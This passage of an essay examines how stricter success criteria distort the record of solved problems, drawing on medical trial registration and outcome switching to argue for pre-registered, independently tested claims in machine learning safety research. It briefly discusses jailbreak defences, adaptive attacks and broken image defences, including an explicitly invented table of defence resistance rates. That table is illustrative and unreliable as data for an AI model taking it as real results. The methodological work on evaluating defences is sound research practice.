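| Start | 20% | 0.9 | 0.3 | 42% |
| Ten years later | 50% | 0.4 | 0.02 | 21% |

The share of declared successes halves while the share of real successes more than doubles, so someone reading only the verdicts would conclude that a decade of effort had made things worse. About 95% of the successes in the later record are real, compared with 43% at the start, but the later record is a poor guide to how many real successes there are.

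Only some kinds of strictness have this drawback. A stronger test of the same aim, such as a better attack within the original limits, mainly lowers *f*, because a method that really works will pass it too. A more demanding aim lowers *a*, because someone who solved the old problem gets no credit under the new one. Barnett made this complaint about the value alignment debate. Critics who demand higher standards often ask for both, but only the stronger test makes the record more accurate about the original problem.

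### Evidence from medicine

Medical researchers have long faced flexible success criteria. A trial of a heart drug may measure deaths, heart attacks, blood pressure and a dozen other things, and if the researchers choose the main outcome after seeing the results, they can often find one that improved. A 1997 US law created ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register where researchers name their main outcome in advance.

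*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for cardiovascular disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with only two of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 on. All of the later teams had registered their trials before publication, while none of the earlier teams had.

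In 12 of the 25 later trials, researchers found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the main one. Without registration, they could have made that measure the main one after seeing the results and reported success in about half of the trials, which is close to the earlier rate.

Kaplan and Irvin considered several other explanations. It is harder for a new drug to beat an effective older drug than a placebo, but the share of trials that used placebos barely changed (60% before and 64% after). Drug companies supported 23 of the 25 later trials, and Kaplan and Irvin expect company influence to produce more positive results, not fewer. There were fewer promising new drugs by 2000, but nearly all the trials tested treatments that people had already studied.

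Two explanations are harder to dismiss. Ordinary medical care for heart disease had improved, so new treatments had less room to improve on it. The NHLBI had also become directly involved in nearly 80% of the trials, whereas outside researchers had initiated most of the earlier ones, and it may have chosen questions whose answers were truly uncertain.

A shift to more demanding outcomes can't account for most of the fall. Many of the earlier trials measured things like blood pressure, weight or the width of an artery, while most of the later ones counted deaths or events such as heart attacks. But even among trials whose main outcome was death or a serious event, Kaplan and Irvin's tables show a benefit in 7 of the 13 earlier trials and 1 of the 21 later ones.

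The study's main weakness is that no trial before 2000 was registered and every trial after it was, so nobody can separate the effect of registration from that of anything else that changed at about that time. Kaplan and Irvin say they can't show that registration caused the fall. Registration is still the explanation that best fits the twelve trials with a benefit on some other measure.

### Switched outcomes

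Researchers can also write down their criteria and then ignore them. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published during six weeks in late 2015, comparing each report with the outcomes the researchers had named before the trial began. Fifty-eight of the reports (87%) contained undisclosed discrepancies. The reports correctly presented 76% of the primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones, and included an average of 5.4 new outcomes per trial that were not labelled as new.

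These figures don't measure how many failed trials became successes. Some of the changes were harmless, and *COMPare* did not measure their effect on the results. Goldacre and colleagues cite a 2015 review that included eight studies of this effect. Switching favoured statistically significant outcomes in half of the trials, and the reviewers thought that was probably an underestimate.

Some journal editors objected that outcomes chosen in advance can turn out to be poor, and that researchers should be able to improve them. The reporting guidelines that *COMPare* used already allow this if the report declares and explains the change. Goldacre and colleagues counted declared changes as correct, and they declared the two measures they added that were not in their own original plan.

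In a second *COMPare* paper, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) describe how the researchers responded. One team objected that *COMPare* had counted each time point as a separate outcome. Their report gave depression and anxiety scores at several points over two years, so this method produced 21 undeclared outcomes from one trial. The objection is fair in that 21 related measurements are not 21 independent chances to find something. But leaving them all out would lower the average number of undeclared outcomes per trial only from 5.4 to about 5.1.

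The project sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials. The journals published 23 of the letters, and two of the five journals published none. So naming criteria in advance achieves little if nobody compares them with the results, and the organisation that published a claim may not want to publish the correction. The NHLBI's close supervision of its later trials may have mattered as much as the register did.

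### What carries over to machine learning

Machine learning safety researchers face much the same temptation as medical researchers to choose a measure after seeing the results. A team that tests a new safety method can report whichever benchmark, attack, metric or cut-off makes it look best, and a reader who sees only that one cannot tell how many others the team tried. Naming the measures in advance would help for the same reason as in medicine.

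Registration would be easier to evade in machine learning, though. A heart trial takes years and thousands of patients, so researchers can't quietly run it once before registering. A team can often run a benchmark in an afternoon, look at the score, and then register the test. Registration would therefore work best with test data the team has never had access to.

Security tests raise a further difficulty, because nobody can write down an adaptive attack before seeing the defence. A team can still commit in advance to the other parts of the criterion, such as what the attacker may change, how much time and computing power the attacker gets, and what attack success rate would mean the defence has failed. The attacker can then devise new attacks within those limits without the defender's claim changing.

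Machine learning tests also become less informative as developers fit their methods to them, whereas a death meant the same thing in 2020 as in 1980.

The fall from 57% to 8% is also not an estimate of *f* for safety research, because those figures measure how often trials found any significant benefit, which is a far weaker claim than having solved heart disease. A trial is a success if the drug prevents one heart attack in ten, but hardly anyone would call a safety problem solved because a method prevented one failure in ten, even though that would be an improvement.

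The largest difference from medicine is that doctors can test a treatment by assigning patients to it at random, but nobody assigns researchers to problems at random. If researchers prefer problems that look solvable, the much-studied ones will have more real successes even if the extra work made no difference. If funders direct people to the hardest problems, the bias is reversed. Even a perfect record of successes therefore wouldn't show how much the extra work helped. Following one problem over time under an unchanged criterion is better, as with robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, but later teams also had more data and computing power, so the improvement doesn't measure the effect of their effort alone.

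### Keeping a better record

People who keep the record could report scores instead of verdicts. A reader learns much more from "Lying fell from 25% to 5% in this setting" than from "solved" or "unsolved", and nobody has to agree on a threshold first. Scores also measure effort-sensitivity more directly, since a reader can check how far they moved in a year of work. They still have the faults of the tests that produced them.

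One score is rarely enough, because a method can do well on an easy test and badly on a hard one. Reporting the same few criteria for every method makes this visible. Consider two made-up defences against jailbreaks:

| Test | Defence from 2024 | Defence from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts resisted from a fixed list | 96% | 99% |
| Attacks resisted when designed for the defence | 15% | 40% |

Suppose the pass mark is 95%, and people tested defences only against the fixed list in 2024 and only against the designed attacks in 2026. The record would then show the problem as solved in 2024 and unsolved in 2026, although the newer defence is better on both tests. A reader who sees both test results for each defence can tell that there has been real progress and that neither defence is good enough. Reporting several criteria does give teams a new chance to pick the most flattering one, so they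 should name the main criterion in advance and report the others whatever the results.

Criteria sometimes have to change, and dated problem statements help when they do. Each statement could give the aim, the threat model, the test, the threshold and the date it was written. People who want a stricter aim would add a new statement and leave the old one in place with its verdict. Medical journals already claim to follow this rule for trial outcomes, accepting changes if the report declares them. When a new test appears, researchers can also run older methods on it, where the code survives, to compare them with newer ones.

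None of this works well if developers do all the testing themselves. Independent testers could estimate *q* by drawing published claims at random, including ones that nobody expects to break, and reporting failed attacks as well as successful ones. In the 2018 retest of image defences, seven out of nine failed. If a random sample of nine claims gave the same result, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 40% to 97%. Estimating it to within ten percentage points either way takes up to about 100 claims. Testers should also check whether anyone has already met the original aim of some problems marked unsolved, because otherwise nobody will have an estimate of *a*.

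Testing published claims takes a lot of work, and the results may annoy the people they concern. *COMPare* needed between one and seven hours per trial just to compare documents, and attacking a defence properly can take much longer. Testers also need somewhere to publish that the original developers and publishers don't control. Goldacre and colleagues put all their data and letters on their own website, where the researchers and editors they had criticised could check every judgement. This turned up two mistakes among the 756 discrepancies the project had reported.
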